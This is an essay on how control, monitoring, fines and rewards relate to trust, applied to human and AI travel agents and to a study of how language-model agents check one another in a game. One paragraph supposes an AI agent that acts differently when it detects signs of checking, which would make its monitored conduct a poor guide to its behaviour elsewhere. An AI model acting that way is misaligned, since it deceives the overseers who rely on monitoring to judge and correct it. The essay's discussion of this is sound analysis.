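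Baltes and colleagues report an argument by Ferrario and Loi that, under the philosophers' condition, explanations of what an AI system is doing can't contribute directly to trust, because reading them is a form of monitoring. Ferrario and Loi allow that explanations can support trust indirectly, by making a person's interaction with the system more trustworthy. For example, a user might read an agent's reasons for ten bookings, find that it weighs price against travel time much as she would, and stop reading. On Ferrario and Loi's view, she begins to trust it around the eleventh booking. On the 1995 definition, her trust could have grown throughout, as each explanation made her a little more willing to let the agent proceed unwatched.

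Baltes and colleagues note that explanations don't consistently raise trust and in many cases lower it. Explanations should lower trust if they reveal mistakes. If a user learns from an explanation that the agent has been ignoring luggage fees, her lower trust in it is probably more accurate.

### Which of these effects apply to AI agents?

Some of the ways control harms trust depend on feelings that an AI agent may not have. An employee may resent a manager who watches her and work less hard. Das and Teng's worry about lost autonomy still applies to an agent that doesn't resent a spending limit, because the limit can prevent it from making a good choice. For example, an agent with a $100 limit can't buy a $120 direct flight that would save its user a $90 night in a hotel, so the user loses money.

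An AI agent could behave strategically, as players in the trust games did, even if it felt no resentment. If an agent acts differently when there are signs that someone is checking, its conduct under monitoring would be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. Experiments with human players can't show whether a particular agent does this.

The problem of hidden motives applies directly to AI agents, because it concerns what the user can infer. Suppose an agent has booked a user's trips for a year with a $100 spending limit and has never lost her more than $100. She can't infer from this whether it would be careful with $500, because it never had the chance to lose that much. But if it also chose the right dates for all 40 trips, she can credit the agent with that, since a spending limit doesn't correct dates.

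So a control hides some kinds of evidence and leaves others intact. A limit on losses still lets the agent make bad choices on a small scale, and the user can learn from its choices. A filter that silently corrected wrong dates would protect her from that mistake just as well, but she would no longer know how often the agent made it. If she concluded from 40 correct bookings that the agent was good with dates and then switched the filter off, she would repeat the trustors' error.

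A control can also help trust develop. Without the $100 limit, this user would never have tried the agent, because she wasn't willing to risk $500 on it. With the limit, she makes a few cheap bookings, finds that they go well, and may later be willing to risk $300. The limit substitutes for trust at the first booking, and the good results then increase her trust. Researchers who look for a single relationship between trust and control would miss one of these effects, depending on when they measured.

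Social control is harder to apply to an AI agent. Magnum's members accept its norms partly because they belong to the cooperative and know one another. A user can screen agents before choosing one, as Magnum screens photographers, but she will mostly learn about the provider and the agent's past performance. Lumineau and colleagues say that people need to trust AI systems, while organisations need control to ensure that the systems fit their values. They give this as a reason for more research and don't test it.

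### Trust as saved checking

Some engineers treat the substitution argument as a description of what trust is. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies Promise Theory, a framework from 2004 for describing cooperation between independent agents, which can be people, programs or even living cells. In this theory, a promise is an intention that one agent shares with another. Burgess thinks trust is at heart an economic matter, because someone who mistrusts a promise has to do the work of checking whether the other party keeps it.

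In his model, the agent that receives a promise forms an estimate V_S of how well the sender will keep it, and compares this with V_R, which represents its own effort in accepting the promise. The difference between them has to go into checking or into accepted risk:

V_R − V_S = ½ρv² + risk

Here v is how often the receiver checks, and ρ sets how much work the checking takes. Rearranging gives the rate of checking:

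v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk) / ρ)

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the difference is 50 and ρ is 1. If the receiver accepts no risk, it checks at a rate of 10. If it accepts a risk of 32, the rate falls to 6 and the work of checking falls from 50 to 18. If the sender's reputation improves enough to eliminate the difference, the receiver doesn't need to check at all.

The equation gives the substitution argument an exact form, but Burgess derives it by analogy with energy in physics and offers no measurements to support it. The equation also doesn't explain why someone accepts risk. A user might stop checking her travel bookings because she expects them to be right, because she is too busy, or because her employer pays for mistakes. All three would lower v, but only the first suggests that she trusts the agent.

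Burgess also observes that machines can sample one another's behaviour at an effectively limitless rate. This casts doubt on the premise that control takes a lot of resources, at least where one machine checks another, although a battery-powered self-driving car has to ration its checking more than a program in a data centre does. If checking took almost no resources, an agent could inspect every message from its partners and would have little need to save effort by trusting them. Control would still be incomplete, because a check finds only the errors that the checker can recognise.

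### Do AI agents trust each other?

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used the cost of checking to measure how AI agents treat one another. Four agents play a series of escape-room games. Each starts with four coins and knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. The team escapes when an agent submits a password made up of all four answers. In each round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or submit a password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. If an agent survives and the team escapes, its score is the number of coins it has left.

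Three of the agents ran on the AI model Chen was testing. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when it would be right. Chen counted how often the agents checked a puzzle, and compared this with the count for a version of the same model that remembered nothing from earlier games. She took less checking as a sign of trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game for six models. The last column is for the case where D was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten.

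| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong once, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was reliable, the first four models checked about 60–85% less than their versions without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini checked about 40% less, but Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether this drop is statistically reliable. When D made a mistake in the first game, most models checked more than they did when D was always right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was practically the same in both cases.

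The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After D's early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 47.5% of its checks at D's puzzle, compared with 7.1% without memory. The two Claude models continued to aim about a quarter of their checks at D, the share expected if they checked all four puzzles equally. When D was right for three games and then wrong twice, both Claude models checked more than they did when D was always right, and they seem to have extended the extra checks to teammates that had made no mistakes.

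Chen considers the objection that the agents are only updating a prediction about D. She accepts that this may be partly true, but she counts updating on a partner's record and acting on it as trust. She adds that the agents don't behave as if they were only counting failures. When D was wrong in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 later aimed 57.3% of its checks at D. When D was wrong in the first and fifth games, it aimed 23.7% of its checks at D, although D had failed as many times and one failure was more recent.

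This comparison is weaker than it looks because the agents never see D give a wrong answer. They have to infer its mistakes when another agent reaches a different answer or when a teammate dies after submitting a password. An agent that checked D less by the fifth game could easily have missed the second failure or blamed somebody else for it, so the agents may not have had the same evidence even though the two schedules contained the same number of failures. Even if the models do depart from ideal updating, they could just be predicting badly. Biswas and colleagues found that people also revise their estimates of an AI system imperfectly, and that can be described without the word "trust".

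The total number of checks includes checks on the three agents that run on the tested model, so a fall in the total may not reflect the agents' opinion of D. For example, an agent might learn from ten successful games that the team usually escapes in the first round, and so submit a password at once. Chen argues that the agents distinguish between partners, but for the Claude models she found no such effect after D's early mistake.

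Under the 1995 definition, Chen measured reliance. The agents left answers unchecked that could have killed them in the game, and they did so more often when past games had gone well. An updated prediction and a goal of scoring coins would be enough to explain this. Calling it trust would also require showing that an AI agent has something of value to lose and is willing to risk it. Chen makes no claim about the models' internal states or about trust in the full human sense. Her measure is still useful to someone assembling a team of AI agents who wants to know how much they will check one another.

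Chen's results also bear on the downsides of control. Across the 11-game series in which D was wrong at least once, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 5.61 times per game and its agents survived 43.8% of the time, while GPT-5.1 checked 1.87 times per game and its agents survived 84.4% of the time. Nearly all the Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that died did so because nobody had submitted a password. Wrong passwords caused only 1% of its deaths, compared with 32% for GPT-5.1. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy.

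That conclusion depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a mistake. Chen's game eliminates an agent in every round without a password, so caution carries a heavy penalty. In the travel case, by contrast, if one of two agents planning a trip together spent an extra minute checking the other's dates, the user would lose almost nothing by waiting and might avoid a $500 mistake. Chen also ran each condition with memory only five or ten times per model.

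## Is trust that rests on punishment and reward really trust?

A trustor can rely on what a trustee stands to gain or lose instead of checking what he does. A client may know that her human travel agent's trade association fines members who cheat, or she may promise him a bonus if the trip goes well. Either way, she has a reason to expect good service whether or not he is honest or wishes her well. An expectation of good conduct that comes from weighing what the trustee stands to gain or lose is called *calculative trust*. If it rests on his fear of punishment, it is called *deterrence-based trust*. Researchers disagree about whether either is really trust.

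### How a penalty changes the odds

Coleman, a sociologist who saw trust as a rational choice, treated trusting someone much like placing a bet. On his rule, a person trusts if she expects to gain more than she expects to lose:

pG > (1 − p)L

Here p is the probability that the trustee will behave well, G is what the trustor gains if he does, and L is what she loses if he doesn't. The rule is equivalent to p > L / (G + L), so it doesn't depend on why p is high. With the same stakes as in the AI travel case, $50 to gain and $500 to lose, the client should hire the agent only if p is above about 0.91. Bigley and Pearce note that on this view trust may lead to a willingness to be vulnerable but does not consist of it.

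The agent can do a similar sum. Suppose he could earn a secret $100 by selling the client a bad flight, and his association catches one cheat in four. If he cares only about his average earnings, a fine deters him when

qF > B

where q is the chance that the association catches him, F is the fine and B is his gain from cheating. The fine therefore has to exceed 100/0.25, or $400. If the association caught only one cheat in eight, it would have to exceed $800. These figures assume that he keeps the $100 even if the association catches him. If he had to give it back, cheating would bring him only $75 on average before the fine, and at one chance in four any fine above $300 would deter him.

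The client doesn't know what kind of agent she is dealing with. Suppose that 80 of every 100 agents would never cheat, 15 would cheat for the $100 they could gain, and 5 would cheat for the $200 they could gain. The association catches one cheat in four, and even those it catches keep what they gained.

| Fine | Agents who would behave well without a fine | Agents who behave well | p | Client's average result |
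|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 0.80 | −$60.00 |
| $450 | 80 | 95 | 0.95 | +$22.50 |
| $900 | 80 | 100 | 1.00 | +$50.00 |

A $450 fine turns a bad bet into a good one without making any agent care more about the client. If the association abolished the fine, p would fall back to 0.80.

A reward can have the same effect on the agent but costs the client more. *The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001), a survey of how economists explain trust, describes a game in which a trustor gains w if the trustee honours her trust, and the trustee gains an extra x if he exploits it. A penalty of d keeps him honest if d > x, and a bonus of a does so if a > x. But the trustor has to pay the bonus every time it works, so it is worth offering only if a + c < w, where c is the cost of monitoring him. In the travel example, the bonus would have to exceed the agent's $100 gain, and the client gains only $50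 from a good trip. The bonus is therefore not worth offering, though a fine might still keep the agent honest.

### Three classifications of trust

In a 1992 account of business relationships, the management scholars Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin counted deterrence as a basis of trust. Lewicki and colleagues compared this account with two later ones in a 2006 review, and showed that researchers had changed both the names for the bases of trust and what those names cover.

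Shapiro and her co-authors call trust *deterrence-based* when a party would gain less from cheating now than it could lose through retaliation or the end of the relationship. Firms can strengthen this trust by dealing with each other often and in several areas of business. Reputation can also deter a firm from cheating, because it may lose its good name among others in its trade. *Knowledge-based trust* comes from knowing someone well enough to predict what they will do. *Identification-based trust* arises when one party has fully taken on the other's preferences, for instance after partners have developed a product together under a shared name.

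In the mid-1990s, Lewicki and Bunker renamed deterrence-based trust "calculus-based trust", because people weigh the benefits of a relationship as well as the penalties for damaging it. They also treated the three types of trust as stages. Every working relationship starts with calculus-based trust, many develop knowledge-based trust, and a few reach identification-based trust. A customer and her dry cleaner may never get past the first stage, because all they need from each other is clean clothes at a fair price.

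According to Lewicki and colleagues, Rousseau and her co-authors rejected deterrence-based trust in *Not so different after all* because they saw trust at the start of a relationship as a substitute for control rather than a means of control. But they kept the name "calculus-based trust" for trust that rests on rational choice, including trust based on credible information about the trustee's intentions or competence.

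| Classification | Type of trust that involves incentives | What it rests on | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin | Deterrence-based | Retaliation and the cost of losing the relationship | Knowledge-based, identification-based |
| Lewicki and Bunker | Calculus-based | These costs and the benefits of keeping the relationship | Knowledge-based, identification-based |
| Rousseau and co-authors | Calculus-based | Deterrence and credible information about the trustee | Relational, institution-based |

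Calculus-based trust therefore means different things in the two later classifications. Lewicki and Bunker added rewards to penalties, while Rousseau and her co-authors added evidence about the trustee. If the client hires her agent because former customers praise his skill, her trust is calculus-based by the second definition, although no incentive is involved. Rousseau and her co-authors also didn't completely separate calculation from deterrence. They wrote that calculus-based trust derives "not only from the existence of deterrence", which implies that deterrence is still one of its sources.

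Researchers have had trouble measuring calculus-based trust. In 1998, Lewicki and Stevenson surveyed people about several of their relationships and found evidence for all three of Lewicki and Bunker's types of trust. Calculus-based trust was highest towards professional contacts, and identification-based trust was highest towards the people respondents trusted most. But in three later studies by McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi, the questions about calculation mostly measured deterrence, and the answers did not form a consistent measure across relationships. The researchers dropped this type and kept the others. The questions may have been poor, but the result is a problem for a theory in which every working relationship begins with calculation.

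### The case against calling it trust

Mayer and colleagues argue that punishment can produce cooperation without trust. In their example, an employee works with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. She cooperates because she sees little risk, though an observer might think she trusts him. They say the same about cases in which someone's own motives will clearly lead him to do what the other person wants, and a large enough reward would create such a case. They think vulnerability is "minimal or absent" in all these cases.

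They also quote a warning from Gambetta, who observed that dictators are often paranoid. Coercion may make people obey in particular matters but also make them more likely to betray the dictator when they get the chance. A dictator who mistook his ministers' obedience for loyalty would be badly wrong about what they would do if he fell ill.

James sees a paradox in how economists explain trust. They start with a situation in which one person could exploit another, then look for incentives that would prevent it. If they succeed, the second person can safely rely on the first, but is no longer exposed to the risk of exploitation that gave trust its meaning. James still uses the word "trust" for both cases, but proposes to distinguish trust that incentives create from trust in situations where people remain vulnerable to one another's choices.

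The economist Oliver Williamson took a stricter view in 1993. He argued that when a firm deals with a partner because it has calculated that the deal is safe enough, it is managing a risk, and calling this trust only causes confusion. He wanted to keep the word for close personal relationships in which people don't calculate.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguishes *assurance*, which is expecting good conduct because of the other person's incentives, from *trust*, which is expecting it because of his character and goodwill. A $900 fine gives the client complete assurance, so she doesn't need to judge her agent. With no fine, she has only her trust in him, which isn't enough. With a $450 fine, her expectation combines the two, since 80 of the 95 agents who would treat her well are honest and the other 15 are afraid of the fine.

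Assurance could keep people from learning to judge others. Yamagishi's research, as Cook summarises it in *Trust in Society*, suggests that people who generally trust others are better at telling who will cheat them. People with little trust avoid risky dealings, and Yamagishi speculates that in distrustful societies they stay within closed circles even when they miss new opportunities by doing so. A client who had only hired agents under the threat of a heavy fine for the agent might likewise be a poor judge of an agent whom nobody could fine. But the research doesn't establish which comes first, and people may trust more because they are already good at spotting cheats.

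### The case for calling it trust

A fine makes cheating less likely, but it doesn't reduce what the client would lose. If the agent cheats and pays $450 to his association, she still loses $500. Unlike a refund, which would protect her even if he cheated, the fine leaves her vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues seem to mean that harm has become so unlikely that she can ignore it.

But a trustee's honesty also makes harm unlikely. If a very high p removes vulnerability, then nobody could trust a friend of perfect integrity, even though trust seems most justified in that case. Some scholars come close to accepting this. Cook says that leaving valuables with a completely trustworthy person involves no risk, and that the political theorist Russell Hardin would not readily count it as trust. If that conclusion seems odd, the difference between trust and deterrence may lie in the reason for p rather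 than in its size.

James's paradox has a similar difficulty. One solution he surveys is to change what people want, for example by supposing that a worker feels guilty when he lets his colleagues down, and he counts this as a way of creating incentives. But if guilt is an incentive, so is almost any motive for treating people well, and very little would count as trust.

Sanctions are also never certain. Under the $450 fine, 5 agents in 100 would still cheat the client, and she knows this when she hires one. Mayer and colleagues' example leaves out this uncertainty because the employee clearly expects the manager to punish her colleague. But most people who rely on a penalty know that a court may be slow or that the culprit may have no money, so they accept some vulnerability, and accepting it willingly looks like trust.

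This reply only partly succeeds. The client would not hire an agent at a p of 0.80, so the fine accounts for her decision. The 1995 definition requires that her willingness not depend on control, but she would be unwilling without the fine. It is more accurate to say that she trusts the agent somewhat, but not enough to take a $500 risk, and that the fine makes up the shortfall.

Hardin offers a better defence, because he counts only some incentives as grounds for trust. In his account of trust as *encapsulated interest*, a person trusts someone to do a particular thing if she believes he has a reason to take her interests into account. He may care about her, or he may just want to keep the relationship going. Cook explains that Hardin distinguishes this from regulatory control. A client can therefore trust an agent who treats her well because he wants her to come back, but not one who does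 so only because he fears a regulator.

The same arithmetic applies to both agents, because losing a customer is also a penalty. If the client would catch her agent cheating one time in four and then leave him, her future business keeps him honest only if it is worth more than $400 to him. If he makes $20 on each trip, he has to expect more than 20 further trips. Shapiro and her co-authors would call this deterrence, since their definition includes the cost of ending a relationship. The 1992 classification therefore places what Hardin regards as a central example of trust under the type that other scholars doubt is trust at all.

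Hardin's distinction is still worth keeping, because the two incentives cover different conduct. A fine punishes only what the rules forbid. Suppose the agent notices that the cheapest flight lands an hour after the client's meeting starts. If the rules don't require him to mention it, an agent who fears only the fine has no reason to. An agent who wants her to come back does have a reason, because he gains from looking after her interests even where no rule covers them. But this reason weakens as the relationship nears its end. If he is retiring next month and doesn't care about her, he has little to lose by cheating her on her last trip.

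A relationship that begins with calculated incentives can also become warmer. Cook describes research by the anthropologist Jean Ensminger among the Orma, cattle herders in north-eastern Kenya. Families used to send their sons to distant camps with the herd. As more sons went to school, owners had to hire strangers, whom they could not easily watch. They paid these herders more than the market wage, so the herders had more to lose by neglecting the cattle. Owners also came to treat some of them as adopted sons. Ensminger thinks the high wage led both sides to trust each other more over time, which reduced the need for monitoring.

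The Orma case supports the idea that an incentive can start a relationship that later rests on loyalty. But an adopted herder who earns above the market rate still has a financial reason to behave well, so the case doesn't show how much loyalty contributes. Testing that would require seeing how herders behave when an owner can no longer afford the higher wage.

The same doubt arises in offices. In *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, Kramer and Cook describe an argument by the political scientist Gary Miller about supervisors who watch their staff less closely in return for extra effort. This looks like an exchange of gifts, but the supervisor could go back to close monitoring, and the workers could do only what the rules demand. Neither side wants this, so these unspoken threats may keep everyone cooperating for years.

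Incentives can also depend on trust. Miller points out elsewhere that some firms pay employees little when they are young and promise them more as they gain seniority. A young employee may work hard for that reward, so the firm doesn't need to trust her as much. But no court will enforce the promise, so the incentive works only if she trusts the owners to keep it.

### How sanctions affect trust and cooperation

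Mulder and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, ran three experiments on what happens to trust when a sanction disappears, using a method they call "Removing The Sanction". Participants faced social dilemmas, in which each member of a group gains by holding back but everyone does better if all contribute. Those who had first experienced a system that penalised people for holding back trusted their fellow group members less than those who had not. When trust had been high to begin with, the sanction also undermined cooperation.

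Cooperation would probably fall after a penalty ended even if the penalty had done no damage, because people would have one less reason to cooperate. Lower trust than in a group that never had a penalty is better evidence that the penalty affected what people thought of one another. Mulder and colleagues use "trust" to mean a belief that others are internally motivated to cooperate, which is close to Yamagishi's sense. Their results are compatible with people expecting plenty of cooperation while a penalty is in force.

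Sanctions could reduce trust in this way even if nobody resented them, because they hide people's motives as binding contracts do. If the travel client has a good trip with no fine in place, she can infer that her agent is one of the 80 who don't cheat. With the $450 fine in place, he could be any of the 95 who don't cheat when they face it, so the chance that he is honest rises only from 80% to 84%.

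Rewards may have the same drawback. In other laboratory experiments, groups that had used both rewards and punishments cooperated less after the researchers removed these sanctions. A moral appeal raised cooperation as much as the sanctions did, and its effect was more likely to last.

Once a group has a sanction, it may find it hard to give up. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) found that having a sanctioning system made people more pessimistic about whether their group could do well, and that support for an existing system was strong whatever feedback people received. A sanction can also push people towards misconduct it doesn't cover. *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) found that when participants had another way to defect, the sanction could leave the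 group worse off, especially when people did not expect others to cooperate. Similarly, an agent facing a fine for selling bad flights might start to overcharge for hotels.

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, studied how people respond to the threat of a fine. They gave two anonymous players 10 money units each. One player, the investor, could send any part of her 10 units to the other, the trustee, and say how much she wanted back. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the trustee then returned as much as he liked. In one condition, the investor had no way to punish the trustee. In the other, she could announce in advance that the trustee would lose 4 units if he returned less than she had asked for. She could also choose not to make this threat, and the trustee knew which she had chosen. The fine did not go to the investor, and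 each pair played only once.

| | No fine available | Investor threatened a fine | Investor declined to threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Average amount returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's average final payoff | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened a fine were still vulnerable. They ended up with 9.2 units on average, less than the 10 they would have had if they had sent nothing, and a third of the trustees they threatened returned nothing. Investors who chose not to threaten a fine got more back. They had also sent more, which could explain the difference, but when Fehr and Rockenbach adjusted for the amounts that investors sent and asked for, a threat still reduced the return by 4.56 units.

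The possibility of a fine did not make trustees less generous. Across both groups that had a fine available, trustees returned about 8.2 units on average, slightly more than the 7.8 they returned when no fine was available. They returned less to investors who threatened a fine and more to those who chose not to. Choosing not to threaten a fine shows a willingness to be vulnerable, which trustees seem to have rewarded.

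The effect of a threat also depended on how much the investor asked for. Returning two thirds of the tripled amount left both players with equal earnings. When investors asked for no more than this, the share that trustees returned was 43% without the threat and 35.2% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). When investors asked for more than two thirds, the threat lowered the share from 60.1% to 22% (p = 0.02). Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people object mainly to sanctions used to get an unfair share.

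By the deterrence formula, the fine in this experiment was far too small to secure the return investors asked for, even though it was certain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deterrence fails when the penalty is large enough. A selfish trustee would return up to 4 units to avoid a fine of 4, but investors who threatened the fine asked for about two thirds of the tripled amount, or nearly 14 units for the average transfer. Threatening it lost investors some of the trustees' goodwill without giving selfish trustees enough reason to comply. James describes a similar problem in a theoretical model by Bohnet, Frey and Huck, where weak enforcement lets a preference for trustworthiness spread but medium enforcement crowds it out.

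In a second experiment with 50 pairs, Fehr and Rockenbach first showed investors how earlier trustees had behaved with and without a threat, and 34 of the 50 investors still chose to threaten a fine. Fehr and Rockenbach infer that these investors wanted cheats to suffer, even if this lowered their own earnings, which suggests that people who rely on punishment aren't always calculating what they will gain from it.

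Punishment can also sustain cooperation. Fehr and Gaechter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, found that cooperation flourished when people could pay to punish others and broke down when they couldn't, although those who punished gained nothing material from it. Fehr and Rockenbach explain the contrast by legitimacy. Someone who pays to punish a person for living off the group's efforts serves the group, while an investor who threatens her trustee is protecting her own money. This fits their finding about unfair demands, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Fehr and Rockenbach's investors had to announce a fixed fine before they knew how the trustee would behave.

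If legitimacy is the reason, it should matter who imposes the penalty on the travel agent. A fine from his association applies to every member, so he can't infer from it what this client thinks of him. If she writes a penalty into their contract, he may take it as a sign that she is suspicious of him, especially if the contract also gives her more than a fair share. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer, 2006) reports that the harm from sanctions depends partly on how much people trust the authority that imposes them. An agent who thought his association was corrupt might resent its fine as much as a penalty from the client.

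## Why do some models of trust in machines leave out punishment and reward?

A $450 fine can keep a human travel agent honest because he knows about it, wants to keep his money and can work out that cheating no longer pays. If his client replaced him with an AI agent and the trade association threatened the software with the same fine, the threat might not change any bookings. Many models of trust in machines leave out such threats and explain trust by how well a machine performs, how it works and what its designers built it to do.

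### Exclusion and silence

Few of these models say outright that they exclude sanctions. The clearest statement is in *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), which proposes a market where AI agents trade with people and with one another. Xu argues that people build trust through relationships, institutions and the legal consequences of breaking a contract, and that none of these can be applied to software. Xu writes that an AI agent "cannot be 'shamed' into compliance", and that nobody can imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way, because it has no legal status, owns nothing and has no drive to survive or prosper. But Xu excludes only the human kinds of sanction, and proposes new ones that software would enforce.

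*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) gives a psychological reason, taken from earlier work by Roesler and co-authors. Trust between people depends on assumptions about their motives and goals, while trust in AI depends on expecting consistent performance. This explanation doesn't mention punishment, but it rules it out. An incentive works by giving someone a motive, so if motives play no part in trust in AI, incentives don't either.

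Most of the other models don't mention punishment or reward. In *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018) list the influences that researchers have found on trust in automation. The list covers the system's reliability, faults and transparency, the operator's self-confidence and culture, and the risk in the situation, but it includes no sanctions. In *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents*, Schwartz, Yaeli and Shlomov (2023) discuss agents built on large language models, which can act on a user's behalf in other software. They group the influences on trust under six headings, from reliability to the way trust develops over time, and none of the six is a penalty or a reward.

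Leaving punishment and reward out of a model isn't an argument against including them. Researchers may omit them because they can't work on a machine, or because no one thought of applying them to one. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, offer some support for the second explanation, observing that research on trust in robots rarely considers what the trustee would gain or lose by acting differently, whereas game theorists include these payoffs in their definition of trust. The two fields had developed their theories in relative isolation for over three decades. Even researchers who know both fields can leave the payoffs out. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed questionnaires about trust in automation and kept their definition as open as possible, but it refers only to the trustee's power over the trustor's goals, not to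 the trustee's own gains and losses.

*Trusting Intelligent Machines*, by Andras, Esterle and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of trust. *Inductive trust* comes from past experience of how something behaves. In *social trust*, the trustor assumes that the machine has goals of its own and reasons strategically about them. In *moral trust*, the two parties share a sense of right and wrong that can override strategy. People who discuss trust between humans and machines most often mean inductive trust, but rewards and punishments belong to social trust. On this account, some models leave out rewards and punishments because researchers have studied social trust between people and between machines, but not between people and machines.

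| Work | What trust in a machine rests on | Treatment of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Proof of what an agent did, and its record | Rules out human sanctions and proposes software ones |
| *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* | Consistent performance | Leaves no room for them, since motives play no part |
| Andras and colleagues | Experience, then the machine's goals, then shared values | Places them in social trust, not inductive trust |
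| Lewis and colleagues | Features of the system, the operator and the situation | Does not list them |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Six headings, including reliability and openness | Does not list them |

### What the models keep

Lee and See's framework, the best known, divides the basis of trust in automation into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). According to *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), Lee and See combined an earlier model of trust in automation with studies of trust between people, including the 1995 model. As a result, the three parts roughly match ability, integrity and benevolence. A user of an AI travel agent might know that it got 38 of its last 40 bookings right (performance), that it counts luggage fees when it compares fares (process), and that its provider built it to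 save travellers money (purpose).

A model of trust that leaves out punishment and reward can still account for their effect on the company behind an agent, through the agent's purpose. For example, a commission on certain flights is an incentive for the provider, not the agent, but a user who learns about it also learns something about what the agent is for.

Other models distinguish cognitive trust from affective or emotional trust. Schwartz and colleagues describe cognitive trust as a reasoned judgement of someone's reliability, competence and integrity, and emotional trust as based on bonds, empathy and shared values. Lewis and colleagues think cognitive trust may dominate with automation, because affective trust between people requires seeing the other person as moved by care and concern. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a review by Glikson and Woolley that found that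 both kinds of trust are shaped by an AI system's abilities and its form, such as a robot body or an on-screen character. A user can have either kind without believing that anyone could punish the system.

All of these models retain trust based on evidence. In experiments that Lewis and colleagues review, operators' trust in a machine with continual faults reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the faults continued. When one subsystem failed, operators also came to distrust other functions that subsystem controlled, but not similar or independent subsystems. People who knew about faults in advance didn't necessarily lose trust. These operators were drawing fairly specific conclusions about what the machine would do next, without anyone promising it rewards or threatening it with punishment. Pochampally and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock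 and co-authors in which features of the system, such as its reliability, predicted trust better than features of the person or the surroundings.

The models also include risk. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring system. The loan officer who uses the score risks lending to someone who won't repay, and the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate than she deserves. The applicant trusts the system if she believes it will work in her interest, and neither she nor the loan officer needs a way to punish it.

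Much of a trust model still applies without punishment and reward, as Coleman's rule shows. The rule weighs the probability of good conduct against the stakes. Sanctions are one thing that could raise that probability, and leaving them out doesn't change the stakes or the other evidence. Some of that other evidence has thin support, though. Lewis and colleagues note that the case for process and purpose has mostly rested on correlations between people's questionnaire answers and their use of automation.

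### Models that keep the payoffs

Some researchers do include what the machine stands to gain or lose. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) wanted a model that a robot could use to decide whom to trust and to notice when someone was trusting it too much. The model has to work whether the robot is trusting or being trusted, and it assigns a reward to each party for every combination of actions. Their example is the trust fall, in which one person leans backwards and another catches her. Her risk is the loss she would suffer if he dropped her, multiplied by the probability that he will. She then compares this risk with how much risk she tolerates.

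A catcher might drop someone because he is weak or because he isn't motivated. A bonus could increase his motivation but not his strength. Most failures of older machines resemble weakness more than lack of motivation, so punishment and reward would have added little to a model of trust in those machines.

Razin and Feigh assign payoffs to a person's choice of whether to let a car drive itself. The numbers are illustrative and account for feelings such as regret.

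| The person's choice | The self-driving mode works | The self-driving mode fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the car drive | 50 | −100 |
| Drives herself | −50 | 30 |

The −50 is her regret if she has an accident while driving a car that could have driven safely, and the 30 is her satisfaction at having been right to doubt it. If *q* is the chance that the self-driving mode works, she does better on average by letting the car drive when

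50q − 100(1 − q) > −50q + 30(1 − q)

This gives *q* > 130/230, or about 0.57. Razin and Feigh also give the car 30 for justifying her trust and −50 for failing her. They allow these payoffs to belong to the car or to its owners, manufacturers, designers or insurers. But her calculation doesn't include the car's payoffs. They matter to her only as a reason to think *q* is high, and she could have a better reason, such as a record of a million miles without a crash.

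Game theorists usually require the trustee to be tempted, meaning that he would gain more by betraying the trustor than by honouring her trust. The car in the example would lose by failing her, so by that rule this isn't a trust game. Razin and Feigh say that research on trust in robots challenges the requirement.

A machine's lack of temptation may explain the omission of sanctions better than anything these researchers say about it. A penalty is useful only when the trustee would otherwise gain by behaving badly. A car that brakes late because its sensor is dirty gains nothing by it, so a penalty would not change how it brakes. When a travel agent program favours flights that pay a commission, there is a gain for a penalty to offset, but it goes to the program's provider.

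### Are there good reasons for the exclusion?

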